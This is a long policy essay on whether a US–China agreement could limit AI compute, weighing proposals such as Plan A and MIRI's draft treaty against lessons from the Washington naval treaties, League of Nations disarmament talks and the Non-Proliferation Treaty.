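Two leaders can also act quickly in an emergency. A US president who wanted to stop a dangerous training run could telephone Xi the same day, whereas the United Nations' AI dialogue does not meet again until May 2027. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games on AI, and in quite a few of them the players representing the United States and China agreed to shut down AI worldwide, though usually too late, after an AI had escaped human control. War games show what the participants find plausible, not what governments would do.

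MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a US–China agreement to wartime alliances between enemies. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. Kokotajlo, who also cites the alliance with the Soviet Union, imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, much as the Allies' staffs planned the war together, rather than a single treaty signed at one meeting.

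The comparison makes cooperation between rivals easier to imagine, but those alliances formed against armies that had already attacked. MIRI accepts that AI is a less obvious enemy and that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The halt it proposes might have to last for decades, far longer than any of the coalitions it lists. The Second World War is also a worrying precedent for smaller countries, because at Yalta in 1945 Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled Poland's eastern border with no Polish representative present.

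### What Washington and Beijing would have to concede

Kokotajlo thinks that China's leaders do not yet take the loss of control over AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse a deal while they believe both. Accidents might persuade them that AI is dangerous, or the leaders might conclude that America's lead in compute will keep them behind until superintelligence arrives. He thinks the United States is more likely to worry about losing control, but its lead also makes it more likely to keep going.

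Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms by publishing them but keep some of its advantage in compute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would probably reject a deal that kept a decisive American lead, because it would see the deal as containment. Kokotajlo replies that negotiators could adjust the concessions until both sides found them acceptable.

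If the two governments cared only about their relative power, Friedman's objection would be decisive, since every gain for one would be a loss for the other. They can both gain only if they also want to avoid some common danger, such as losing control of AI or going to war over it. Negotiators cannot make them want this by adjusting the terms, so the proposal depends on how seriously both governments take these dangers. Gao Wen's remark in Hong Kong that development is paramount suggests that senior Chinese advisers do not yet take them seriously enough.

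The critical essay also questions whether China will think it is losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, power plants and industrial robots. A confident government might see no need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history. One of Plan A's authors conceded in reply that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but added that the United States would then have more. Whichever country is ahead will therefore be hard to persuade.

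Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A might have been better if the United States had regulated its own companies first, then sought a deal if China raced ahead. He suggests, for example, requiring AI companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses, without detailed analysis, that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. China might not gain much ground, because its developers copy many American ideas and would have fewer to copy.

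This sequence would give China some evidence of American restraint before it had to commit itself, but it would also give away part of what the United States could offer in exchange. Meanwhile, either government could locate its own chips, which Kokotajlo considers essential. He worries that smuggling past American export controls has left Beijing unable to account for all the chips in China, so even if it wanted a deal, it could not prove that none of them were in a secret project.

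### Joint rule by two powers

A limit enforced by both superpowers would remove the choice between the United States and China that Brookings wants middle powers to preserve. Other countries could no longer threaten to turn to Beijing, and Forethought's bargaining advice depends on that threat. The two superpowers might also relax the rules for themselves while keeping them strict for everyone else, as many countries without nuclear weapons have accused the nuclear powers of doing.

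A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the governments with the power to carry out Plan A could agree to drop any safeguards it includes for everyone else and keep the rest. The Consortium has no voting rules that would stop them. According to the essay, China would probably not accept any rules that allowed a group of democracies to outvote it.

Rule by two powers might still be better for other countries than a race that one power wins. Kokotajlo argues that people in Britain, India and elsewhere outside the United States should be terrified of the United States getting superintelligence alone. Plan A would also help these countries' companies catch up, because research would be published. MIRI's draft would not, since it would stop everyone from advancing. A country with its own AI ambitions would probably find a junior place easier to accept under Plan A than under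 MIRI's draft, while a country with none would lose little under either.

Some middle powers might not accept a junior role. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers" (countries other than the United States and China that could work together on AI) could pool enough compute to build frontier models within a few years. They would probably need far more investment to stay at the frontier. They also have strong ties to top talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the two superpowers. If this is right, Alexander is wrong to treat their participation as optional.

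*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the summary of the same proposal, urges bridge powers to act before a two-power order is established. A US–China accord might make this more urgent, because other governments that expected to face a ceiling in two years would have a reason to build as much as they could first. Washington and Beijing could reduce that incentive by announcing that new data centres would count against a country's later allowance.

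### Allies with most to fear

American allies would also feel the fear of abandonment that Snyder described, and a compute limit would require the United States to conciliate China more than any agreement between the two countries has so far.

Taiwan would probably be the hardest case. In Alexander's account, the United States and China would tell the factories that make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. He says the factories are all in the two countries or in "client states kept on very short leashes". TSMC makes its most advanced chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Chinese officials would therefore have a right to inspect the island's most valuable industry under a deal Taiwan had not negotiated.

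Canada would have to accept Chinese data centres that Beijing had put there so that American forces could overrun them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this. Mowshowitz thinks they might if the economic benefits were large enough. Kokotajlo would choose another country if Canada refused, and expects that hosts could ask for a share of the data centres and to be shown what happens inside them. Hosting could give a small country some influence that a two-power deal would otherwise deny it, but it would also be the first place the two powers' forces met if the deal failed.

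Consulting allies early would help relations with them but lose some of the advantage of starting with only two countries. The United States might do better to consult only the allies whose factories the limit depends on, mainly Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. It could also promise all its allies beforehand that it would keep their defence treaties out of the talks with China. China might well raise the subject anyway, but a public promise would make it harder for the United States to give way.

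### Whether to talk without signing

In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports a crisis channel between the two governments and discussions about military AI, which would not restrict American developers. It opposes enforceable limits because it expects the side that complies to lose ground to the side that cheats.

R Street gives two historical examples of arms treaties that failed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers and seemed to work for about a decade. After Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, the other countries were left with navies they had designed around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and stayed in it, but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks AI carries both risks, because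 nobody can tell a permitted research programme from a forbidden one and AI has no measure equivalent to a ship's tonnage.

Advocates of verification have a good answer to the point about tonnage. MIRI and the AI Futures Project would count chips and then check what the chips were doing. Chips are easier to find than parameters (a model's adjustable internal numbers), and R Street observes that the number of parameters is a poor guide to what a model can do. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so its failure is a strong argument against a compute limit without inspection, but a much weaker one against a limit with inspection.

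Withdrawal is harder to deal with. MIRI's draft would give a departing state 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and other members could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. A state that left to race would be very unlikely to cooperate. These terms would make it easier for other members to justify using force, but they would have to be willing to use it against the United States or China. Plan A's means of destruction would not require the departing state's cooperation unless its engineers had found a way around the coded messages.

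R Street's argument is most persuasive on research. MIRI would have inspectors interview researchers, place auditors in selected organisations and protect whistleblowers, but these measures are less reliable than counting chips. Better algorithms would also make any hidden chips more useful. Alexander accepts that once developers can train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware, a deal between governments that do not trust each other becomes impossible. He also notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project would let AI advance during the deal partly because it expects any deal to break down eventually.

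Whether the remaining risk of cheating is acceptable depends on the danger of having no limit. Suppose an American official thinks that falling behind a cheating China would be half as bad as losing control of AI. If signing raised the chance of falling behind by 10 percentage points, it would have to lower the chance of losing control by more than 5 points to be worthwhile. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, so he could easily expect a limit to lower the chance by that much. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent could not, because a limit could lower it by at most 2 points.

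Kokotajlo and R Street could still agree on some next steps. Kokotajlo wants governments to pay for verification equipment now, and R Street complains that the American and Chinese governments have sent diplomats and finance officials to talks that need engineers. American and Chinese engineers could test monitoring devices together without either government signing a limit. If the devices failed, R Street's case would be much stronger. If they worked, both governments would know more about what they could safely sign.

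## Does the order matter? Naval and League of Nations negotiations, 1921–1935

Governments argued several times between the world wars over whether security promises should come before, with or after limits on arms. In 1921 and 1922, the leading naval powers ended an alliance and limited their battleships in one settlement. Members of the League of Nations then spent more than a decade trying to exchange security guarantees for disarmament. In 1935, Britain made a separate naval deal with Germany while older multilateral limits were still in force.

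### An alliance in the way of a naval limit

Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902. By 1921 the United States wanted the alliance to end, because the Americans were competing with Japan for influence in China and the Pacific, and the two navies saw each other as the most likely enemy. The three countries were also in a naval race. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the United States and Japan had continued their large wartime building programmes, and Britain felt forced to match them.

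The Anglo-Japanese alliance affected how many ships the Americans thought they needed. When the Washington Conference opened in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan hold capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3. If Britain and Japan fought together, they would have eight capital ships for every five American ones. If they did not, the United States would equal Britain and outnumber Japan. Britain had rewritten the alliance in 1911 so that it would probably never have to fight the United States, but many Americans still distrusted the alliance.

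British leaders still hoped to renew the alliance with Japan as late as the summer of 1921. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an essay by an American naval critic, says that Britain came to the conference hoping that the United States would join the alliance. Instead, Britain, Japan, the United States and France signed the Four-Power Treaty in December, which replaced the alliance. They promised to respect one another's islands in the Pacific and to consult in a crisis, but not to fight for one another.

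The naval treaty followed in February 1922. The signatories agreed to scrap many capital ships and, with a few exceptions, to build no more for ten years. France and Italy signed too, with much smaller allowances, because Britain did not want to be the only European power under a limit. So the treaty began as a bargain among the three largest navies and took in others whose absence would have worried one of them. Advocates of a US–China agreement propose roughly the same approach for compute.

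Capistrano (2022) argues in *Far Eastern questions*, using British archives, that none of the Washington treaties could have emerged without a wider settlement that also covered China. In this account, British diplomats mediated between the Americans and the Japanese while letting the Americans appear to lead. Ten years after the treaties, the French government made a similar claim in the League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932), writing that the agreement on the Pacific had made the naval treaty possible. France was asking for guarantees of its own at the time, so it had a motive to read the history this way.

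If they are right, the case supports the critics of early security partnerships in one respect, since an alliance with one power was an obstacle to a limit with another. But Britain and Japan got a consultative treaty in place of their alliance, and Japan got an additional benefit.

### What Japan received and resented

The Japanese navy calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American naval planners had reached much the same figure, so they insisted on limiting Japan to 60 per cent, and any ratio that satisfied one navy would worry the other.

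Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60 per cent and won two concessions. Japan kept its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted it to scrap. More importantly, Article XIX of the treaty barred the United States, Britain and Japan from adding fortifications to many of their Pacific islands.

The ban on fortifications made the ratio more favourable to Japan. Without a strong base west of Hawaii, the American fleet would have to cross thousands of miles of ocean before it could fight near Japan. If the crossing reduced its fighting strength by a third (an invented figure), the American 10 would count as about 6.7, and Japan's 6 would be 90 per cent of the force it faced. The critic in the Teaching American History essay thought that Japan could now take Guam and most of the Philippines within about a fortnight, and that the United States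 would need about three years to regain a base in the region. The critic dismissed the argument over whether Japan should get 6 or 7 as "a cloud of dust" hiding its real objective.

Other concessions can evidently persuade a country to accept a lower limit than its rival's. A country allowed fewer AI chips might likewise ask for limits on where the rival could put its chips or how it could use them.

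Many Japanese officers resented the ratio anyway. Matthew Costlow, a former Pentagon official who is sceptical of arms control, reports that on the day Japan accepted it, the senior naval officer Kato Kanji shouted in tears that, for him, war with America had begun. The navy's leaders in Tokyo were calmer. They had told the delegation that it must secure 70 per cent but also that the conference must succeed, because Japan could not win a shipbuilding race against the United States.

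The end of the alliance with Britain also caused resentment in Japan and may have weakened later support for the naval limits. As an ally, Britain could urge restraint on Japan and speak for it in Washington. The Four-Power Treaty, which replaced the alliance, provided only for consultation. When opponents in the Japanese navy began to challenge the limits openly, around the London naval conference of 1930, Japan had no ally whose goodwill it would lose by abandoning them. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired two years later.

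The evidence for this is weak. The complaints Costlow quotes are about the ratio, and Japanese officers would presumably have disliked an inferior ratio with or without a British ally. By 1934 Japan had also been through the Depression, its army had seized Manchuria, and it had announced that it was leaving the League. The alliance seems unlikely to have restrained Japan through all this, or even to have survived it.

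Costlow's simpler explanation for the limit is that all three governments already wanted to spend less. British planners assumed there would be no great war for ten years, the US Congress wanted smaller budgets, and Kato Tomosaburo had concluded that Japan could not afford the fleet he had planned. According to the American naval critic, Japan was spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy. Cost probably explains why the three governments wanted a limit, but not how they agreed on one, since the United States would have found the 5:5:3 ratio much less attractive if Britain and Japan had still been allied.

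### France's demand for security first

At Washington, the French prime minister, Aristide Briand, refused to consider limits on armies. In 1919 Britain and the United States had promised to defend France against Germany, but the US Senate never approved the American promise, and the British one lapsed with it. Having been abandoned once, France wanted help it could count on before it gave up more troops.

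The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, committed members to reduce their armaments to the lowest point consistent with national safety. In September 1922 the League's Assembly accepted much of the French argument in Resolution XIV, which stated that many governments could not seriously reduce their armaments unless they received a satisfactory guarantee of their safety in exchange.

Military officers from several countries then tried to work out how far a country could disarm in return for a guarantee. In the League of Nations' *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923), the Belgian, Brazilian, French and Swedish delegations thought that foreign help would always be worth less than the same forces at home, because it might arrive late, too many people would know the plans, and it would depend on a vote in a foreign parliament. They suggested calculating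 a "substitution value" for it, much as the earlier invented example discounted a guarantee that had a 75 per cent chance of holding. But each government would judge the value for itself, so one that wanted to keep its army could always say that the guarantee was worth little.

The same report contains the first version of the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance, which merged a British plan for a general guarantee with a French plan for smaller defensive pacts. Members would help any attacked member that had reduced its armaments. The League Council, a small body that included the great powers, would have four days to identify the aggressor. Because this help would be slow, groups of members could also sign partial treaties with military plans prepared in advance. The Council would examine each partial treaty, and other states could join if the existing parties agreed.

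This arrangement is the closest historical precedent for building bilateral deals into a multilateral limit. The French trade unionist Léon Jouhaux, a member of the commission, thought it would also restrain allies. If the Council named one partner in a pact as the aggressor, the other would have to help fight it, so neither could count on support for a reckless policy. The Italian members doubted that states already at war would stop because the Council ordered them to.

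### Who feared a return of rival alliances

The League sent an amended version to governments, and its *Treaty of Mutual Assistance* collects 28 written replies from 1924. The governments disagreed sharply over the partial treaties.

| View of partial treaties | Governments | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | France, Poland, Belgium, Latvia, Greece | Prepared help is faster and more certain than general help |
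| A lesser evil | Czechoslovakia | Such treaties will exist anyway, and the League could supervise them |
| Worried about rival groups | Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Bulgaria | Partial treaties could bring back the hostile alliances that preceded the war |
| Opposed to linking guarantees and limits | Soviet Union | The link would delay disarmament indefinitely |

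Most governments in favour feared a neighbour. France, Belgium and Poland bordered Germany, Latvia bordered the Soviet Union, and Greece complained about both Bulgaria and Turkey. Poland called the partial treaties the only genuine guarantees on offer. The French government said it had already halved the length of military service because of the Covenant alone, and would cut further only in return for outside support of equal value and speed. But some exposed countries were less enthusiastic. Romania wanted a simple treaty that covered everybody, and Estonia would have preferred one but was willing to sign the draft.

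Germany made the fullest case against partial treaties. In its reply, it argued that a state facing such a pact would feel constantly threatened and would look for pacts of its own, a problem known as the security dilemma. Germany had an obvious interest in pointing this out, since the peace treaty had disarmed it and its neighbours' pacts would be aimed at it. Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands raised the same worry, and their objections carry more weight because all three had stayed neutral in the war and nobody was planning an alliance against them.

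The combined design did not satisfy either side. France thought the general guarantee alone would have little military value, but the partial treaties France wanted alarmed other governments. Britain called the general guarantee so precarious that no responsible government would disarm in return for it, and did not believe that League supervision would make the partial treaties safe.

Britain also objected because its naval staff thought that keeping the treaty's promises would require a larger navy. Greece likewise feared that a general guarantee would oblige every member to keep substantial forces ready. These objections are a problem for any plan to exchange protection for restraint. A country that promised to defend its allies against attacks using AI might ask for a higher compute ceiling than theirs, and its rivals would probably refuse.

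The Soviet reply criticised the sequence. Governments would first agree on a guarantee in principle, then each would say how far it could disarm, the Council would draw up a general plan, and members would undertake to carry it out. The guarantee would take effect only after that, and a failure at any step would block the rest. Moscow wanted to limit armies at once, based on each country's area, population and revenue. It was outside the League and feared that the great powers would use the League's sanctions against it, so it had its own reasons for wanting limits without guarantees. But Finland, which supported the treaty's aims, saw much the same difficulty, because governments would have to propose reductions before they knew how much help they could expect.

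*Arbitration, Security and Reduction of Armaments* (Politis and Benes, 1924) reports that eighteen governments approved the draft in principle. Britain's refusal in July 1924 ended its chances of adoption, because a guarantee without the largest navy in Europe was worth much less to everyone else.

### A guarantee that waited for disarmament

The League produced a replacement, the Geneva Protocol, within three months. The Protocol's two main rapporteurs, the Greek diplomat Nikolaos Politis and the Czechoslovak foreign minister Edvard Beneš, tried to answer the objections to the draft. Members would have to submit every dispute to peaceful settlement. If a state refused and went to war, the others would presume it was the aggressor unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise, so one friendly Council member could not protect it. The Protocol still allowed partial treaties, but they would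 operate only after the Council had called for sanctions, and any League member could join them.

The Protocol also addressed the problem of sequence by making its obligations depend on disarmament. Governments would ratify it first, but it would bind none of them until a disarmament conference had adopted a plan to reduce armaments. If members then failed to carry out the plan, the Protocol would lapse. Britain would therefore have to give a guarantee only if disarmament went ahead, and France would not have to disarm without that guarantee. A compute treaty could similarly have its security guarantees take effect on the same day as its ceiling.

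In *The Geneva Protocol* (1925), the American lawyer David Hunter Miller pointed out a weakness in this design. The Protocol depended entirely on the success of the conference but did not oblige any government to accept a particular plan there. A government could therefore ratify the Protocol, refuse every plan and never have to help anyone.

The Protocol never took effect, so the device was never tested. All 48 governments that voted in the Assembly recommended the Protocol, but by the end of 1924 only sixteen had signed it and only Czechoslovakia had ratified it. Britain's new Conservative government rejected it in March 1925. Like several of the dominions, it did not want open-ended duties around the world. It also feared that a British blockade of an aggressor would lead to a clash with the United States, which had never joined the League. These were objections to giving the guarantee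 at all, so changing the order of the steps would not have met them.

### Locarno and the Disarmament Conference

Britain preferred a guarantee that covered only the frontiers it cared about most. In October 1925, at Locarno in Switzerland, Germany promised not to attack France or Belgium, and they promised not to attack Germany. Britain and Italy undertook to help whichever side was attacked. Unlike the pacts the German government had complained about in 1924, this one included and protected Germany. It did not cover Germany's eastern frontiers, so France made separate treaties of assistance with Poland and Czechoslovakia.

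Locarno was a test of settling security before disarmament. In the *Final Protocol of the Locarno Conference, 1925*, the seven governments said they were convinced that the treaties would hasten disarmament. Relations improved, and Germany joined the League in 1926. But the general disarmament conference did not open until February 1932, and it never produced a treaty.

The form of the guarantee may have been part of the trouble. Britain had promised to defend France against Germany and Germany against France, so it could hardly make detailed war plans with either. The League's military advisers had said in 1923 that help without a prepared plan would come too late. A guarantee that reassures both rivals can therefore be less practically useful to each. In 1932, France did not feel safe enough to make large arms cuts.

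By then France no longer asked for security strictly before disarmament. Its November 1932 plan, in the same League of Nations memorandum, called for progress on both "on parallel lines". Under the plan, all the powers at the conference would consult if anyone broke the 1928 pact renouncing war, and would cut economic ties with the aggressor. European states would also promise one another military help. Their armies would become short-service forces without powerful tanks or artillery. Those weapons would go to small contingents reserved for the League or into stores under international supervision. Inspectors would visit at least once a year, and Germany would gradually gain equal military status.

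Britain did not want the new commitments in Europe that this plan would have needed, and Germany wanted equality soon. Germany's complaint had some basis, because the Treaty of Versailles had presented German disarmament as a step towards a general limitation of armaments, which had still not happened thirteen years later. In December 1932 the main powers promised Germany equal rights within a system that would give security to all, but they left open whether equality or security would come first. Hitler became chancellor the following month and took Germany out of the conference and the League in October 1933. In April 1934 France refused to negotiate further over German rearmament, and the conference soon petered out.

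Supporters of putting security before disarmament can fairly say that Locarno was incomplete, since it left out eastern Europe and did not provide for joint military planning between France and Britain. France tried to fill these gaps with separate pacts, but critics can say that these made matters worse. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, he said that France's 1935 pact with the Soviet Union had broken the Locarno bargain. This was probably an excuse, since he wanted to remilitarise the Rhineland anyway, but the pact made the move easier to justify.

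The League's record is better evidence about the effects of delay than about the effects of order. Nearly ten years passed between Resolution XIV and the opening of the conference, during which the state under the strictest limits became steadily less willing to accept them. A similar delay would be very damaging in AI because algorithms improve so fast.

### Britain's private deal with Germany

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, by contrast, allowed Germany to exceed existing multilateral limits. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted Germany to a small surface fleet and no submarines. Hitler was openly rearming by March 1935, and in April Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa and condemned the rearmament. On 18 June, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a fleet with 35 per cent of the British Empire's naval tonnage. For submarines the limit was 45 per cent, with a right to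 build up to parity.

Britain wanted to cap the German navy before it grew, especially because Japan had just given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty and might soon build without limit. Germany wanted others to recognize its right to rearm, and Hitler hoped to draw Britain away from France. France wanted Britain to keep to a common front and protested that it had no right to unilaterally release Germany from a treaty that many states had signed.

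The agreement had some success as a bilateral limit. In 1937 Germany signed a second agreement with Britain, accepting rules on the size of warships that Britain, France and the United States had negotiated in London the year before. The Soviet Union made a similar agreement with Britain on the same day. A deal between two rivals had led one of them into wider rules, as advocates of a US–China accord hope would happen with compute. But Hitler renounced the agreements with Britain in April 1939. His surface fleet was still well below the 35 per cent ceiling, but this is weak evidence that the ceiling had held it back, because German shipyards could hardly have built much faster.

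The agreement also did damage, because it undermined the Stresa front two months after the front was created and relaxed a multilateral limit without the other parties' consent. France's allowance of capital ships at Washington had been about a third of Britain's, so 35 per cent entitled Germany to roughly as many as France. The naval treaties separately limited the new capital ships that France could begin before 1937 to a total of 70,000 tons. In October 1935, France began a battleship that took it over this limit, and answered British complaints by pointing to the deal with Germany. France probably built the ship mainly in response to Italy's new battleships, but the agreement had left Britain poorly placed to object.

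Six months before Britain signed its 1935 naval agreement with Germany, Japan had given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, so Britain did not cause the collapse of the Washington limits. A compute treaty would still need a rule for separate deals with outsiders. A member might offer a dangerous outsider a private ceiling higher than the treaty's, reasonably arguing that some limit was better than none. The treaty could require the other members' approval for any such offer. This would take longer but make them less likely to abandon their own limits in response.

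### From battleships to chips

These negotiations are a very small sample, and they were not independent. Mostly the same governments took part, and each negotiation influenced the next, as when France cited the Washington treaties at Geneva. The one that produced a working limit had advantages besides its sequence. It concerned three main navies instead of dozens of armies, the participants badly wanted to save money, and the weapons were easy to count.

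A battleship took years to build, in one of a few known shipyards, and a foreign naval attaché could tell roughly how large it was. The Washington treaty therefore worked without inspectors. Even so, governments cheated on tonnage. Germany's *Bismarck*, for example, was several thousand tons over the 35,000-ton limit Germany had accepted in 1937. Large data centres are about as conspicuous as shipyards, but outsiders can't see what the chips inside are doing. To limit compute, governments would need much better inspection than they had in 1922, or much more trust in each other.

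Naval competition also moved to ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Costlow notes that the signatories could build as many cruisers of up to 10,000 tons as they liked, and that Japan soon led the world in designing heavy cruisers. A limit on compute would probably lead developers to put more effort into algorithms. Saving money may also be a weaker motive for limiting compute than it was for limiting navies, because private companies pay for most AI data centres and expect to profit from them.

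The governments that agreed to limit large warships at the Washington Conference also tried to limit other weapons there and failed. In its reply to the League of Nations, the United States recalled that the conference could not agree on smaller warships and made no progress on armies. The Four-Power Treaty had calmed fears of a war in the Pacific, and the powers could then limit the ships they would have used in it. France kept a large army because it feared Germany, and a promise to respect islands in the Pacific did not reduce that fear. By the same reasoning, a defence treaty might help with a compute limit if a government wants chips because it fears invasion, but would do little if the government fears falling behind economically.

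## Do protected states restrain themselves? The nuclear treaty

Governments between the wars never completed a deal to trade security guarantees for disarmament. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a longer and more encouraging record, because many of the countries that renounced nuclear weapons under it already had an American or Soviet promise of protection. NATO dates from 1949 and the US alliances with Japan and South Korea from the early 1950s, while the treaty did not open for signature until July 1968. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), the reasoning was that a country could do without its own bomb if it was certain that its superpower ally would protect it from the other superpower.

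These alliances came before the treaty, which is the order that supporters of early security partnerships recommend, although nobody formed them to prepare for a treaty. Protected countries generally accepted the treaty sooner, but it is much less clear whether they did so because they felt safe or because their protector insisted.

### Who joined sooner

Verdier, whose formal model sorted countries by how much it would take to win them over, also tested whether security guarantees affected countries' actual decisions to ratify the treaty. His fullest test covers 157 countries, excluding the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises. For each year, he compared the countries that ratified with those that had not yet done so. The average wait before ratifying was about eight years. A country counted as protected if the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) had a formal duty to defend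 it.

The table shows how much faster or slower countries with each characteristic ratified, after allowing for the others.

| Characteristic | Change in the yearly rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| A superpower's promise of defence | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact | −57% |
| A long-running rivalry with another state | −41% |
| Income per person one standard deviation above average | −35% |
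| Population one standard deviation above average | −23% |
| American aid per person one standard deviation above average | +4% |
| The years 1991–2002 | +131% |

If 10 per cent of the unprotected countries still outside the treaty ratified each year, for example, about 17 per cent of similar protected countries would do so. After five years, 41 per cent of the unprotected countries and 61 per cent of the protected ones would have joined.

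This result depends on separating members of the Rio Pact, a 1947 alliance between the United States and Latin American countries, from other protected countries. Before Verdier did this, the estimated effect of a guarantee was smaller and not statistically significant. He made the change after looking at the data, and he has no firm explanation for the exception beyond the region's "love-hate" relationship with Washington. Together, the first two figures in the table imply that Rio Pact members ratified about a quarter more slowly than similar countries with no guarantee. Latin American governments had negotiated their own regional ban on nuclear weapons in 1967, which may have made the global treaty seem less urgent.

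All but six of the 157 countries eventually ratified the treaty, so the test shows what made countries join sooner, not what stopped them from building weapons. Iraq and Libya both joined the treaty and then violated it. The protected group also includes Soviet allies in Eastern Europe, which had little freedom to refuse a treaty that the Soviet Union had helped write.

Norway and Sweden illustrate the effect of protection better than the averages do. According to Verdier, Norway ruled out nuclear weapons once it was in NATO, while neutral Sweden kept a weapons programme until 1972. But Sweden gave up its programme without an alliance. Its prime minister, Tage Erlander, had told the Americans in 1963 that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got the bomb, and that he hoped an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the choice. The multilateral limit itself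 seems to have given Sweden much of its reassurance.

After China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, Indian officials asked the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain for assurances against nuclear attack. The three governments offered only a promise to act through the UN Security Council, where each of them had a veto. India refused to sign the treaty, but it also objected that the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, so a firmer guarantee might not have changed its mind.

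### Which promises mattered

Other researchers have studied weapons programmes instead of treaty signatures. In the introduction to a journal issue they edited, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report that Bleek and Lorber's article in the issue supports the usual view that nuclear guarantees reduce recipients' incentives to develop their own weapons.

Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, examined three kinds of commitment separately and got less uniform results. He found strong evidence that hosting a protector's nuclear weapons reduces a country's motive to build its own, very limited evidence that an alliance does, and no evidence that hosting foreign troops does. On these findings, a defence treaty does little to reduce that motive unless the protector also stations nuclear weapons on the ally's territory.

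Protectors do not hand out commitments at random, which complicates any comparison between states that have them and states that don't. Reiter points out that a threatened country may refuse foreign nuclear weapons because it fears being drawn into its protector's wars. The countries that accepted such weapons therefore probably already trusted the United States most, and they might have shown the same restraint without them.

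The bias can also run the other way, because countries usually seek protection when they are in danger. If a guarantee halved the chance that a country would explore building a bomb, but protected countries faced threats that would otherwise make them four times as likely as other countries to do so, they would still be twice as likely, even though every guarantee had worked. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, adds that a country's nuclear activity can itself bring a stronger commitment from its protector, so some guarantees are partly a result of the behaviour they are supposed to prevent.

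A country also needs the means to build a bomb and to survive the attempt. Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers and is strong enough relative to its enemies. A weak protected state may therefore hold back because it lacks the opportunity, and its ally will get undeserved credit.

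Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so it is hard to separate all these influences. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, found that few of the variables researchers have proposed explain the pattern well, and even fewer improve predictions. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, agrees that most quantitative work has these problems. The evidence on the treaty itself is no firmer. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts six studies that associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven that found mixed results or no significant relationship.

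Guarantees probably helped, judging from the statistics, but nobody has measured well by how much. The histories of individual allies are more useful for understanding how they did so.

### West Germany, Japan and South Korea

According to Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018), more than half of the roughly 30 countries that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945 were aligned with the United States. Only three had defensive alliances with the Soviet Union. Lanoszka thinks alliances restrain allies but break down more easily than many scholars assume.

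In his account, allies know that a written promise may be vague and that no world government will enforce it, so they look at what the protector has deployed. He thinks they pay more attention to conventional troops than to short-range nuclear weapons, because troops can fight and also draw the protector into a war. A large withdrawal that the ally did not agree to, or even the expectation of one, can lead it to consider getting a bomb.

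West Germany fits this account fairly well. It promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, as part of the settlement that brought it into NATO. In 1956, newspapers reported that the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut American forces by 800,000. The report alarmed Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, and in 1957 and 1958 his government agreed to work on nuclear weapons with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle ended the project. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1975.

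In Japan, the main shock was China's nuclear test in October 1964. Prime Minister Sato Eisaku told the American ambassador that it was common sense to have nuclear weapons if the other side had them. President Lyndon Johnson assured him the following January that the United States would protect Japan. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. Lanoszka says that the Ford administration could have pushed harder for a clear Japanese commitment but chose not to, for diplomatic and possibly economic reasons. Both Japan and West Germany gave up nuclear weapons but kept some of the means of making them, namely the ability to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

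South Korea went furthest. After President Richard Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops in the early 1970s, President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme. Between 1974 and 1976 the United States made South Korea ratify the treaty and used the mixture of threats and promises that Verdier describes to stop it from buying a French plutonium plant. Jimmy Carter then took office planning to withdraw all American ground forces from South Korea.

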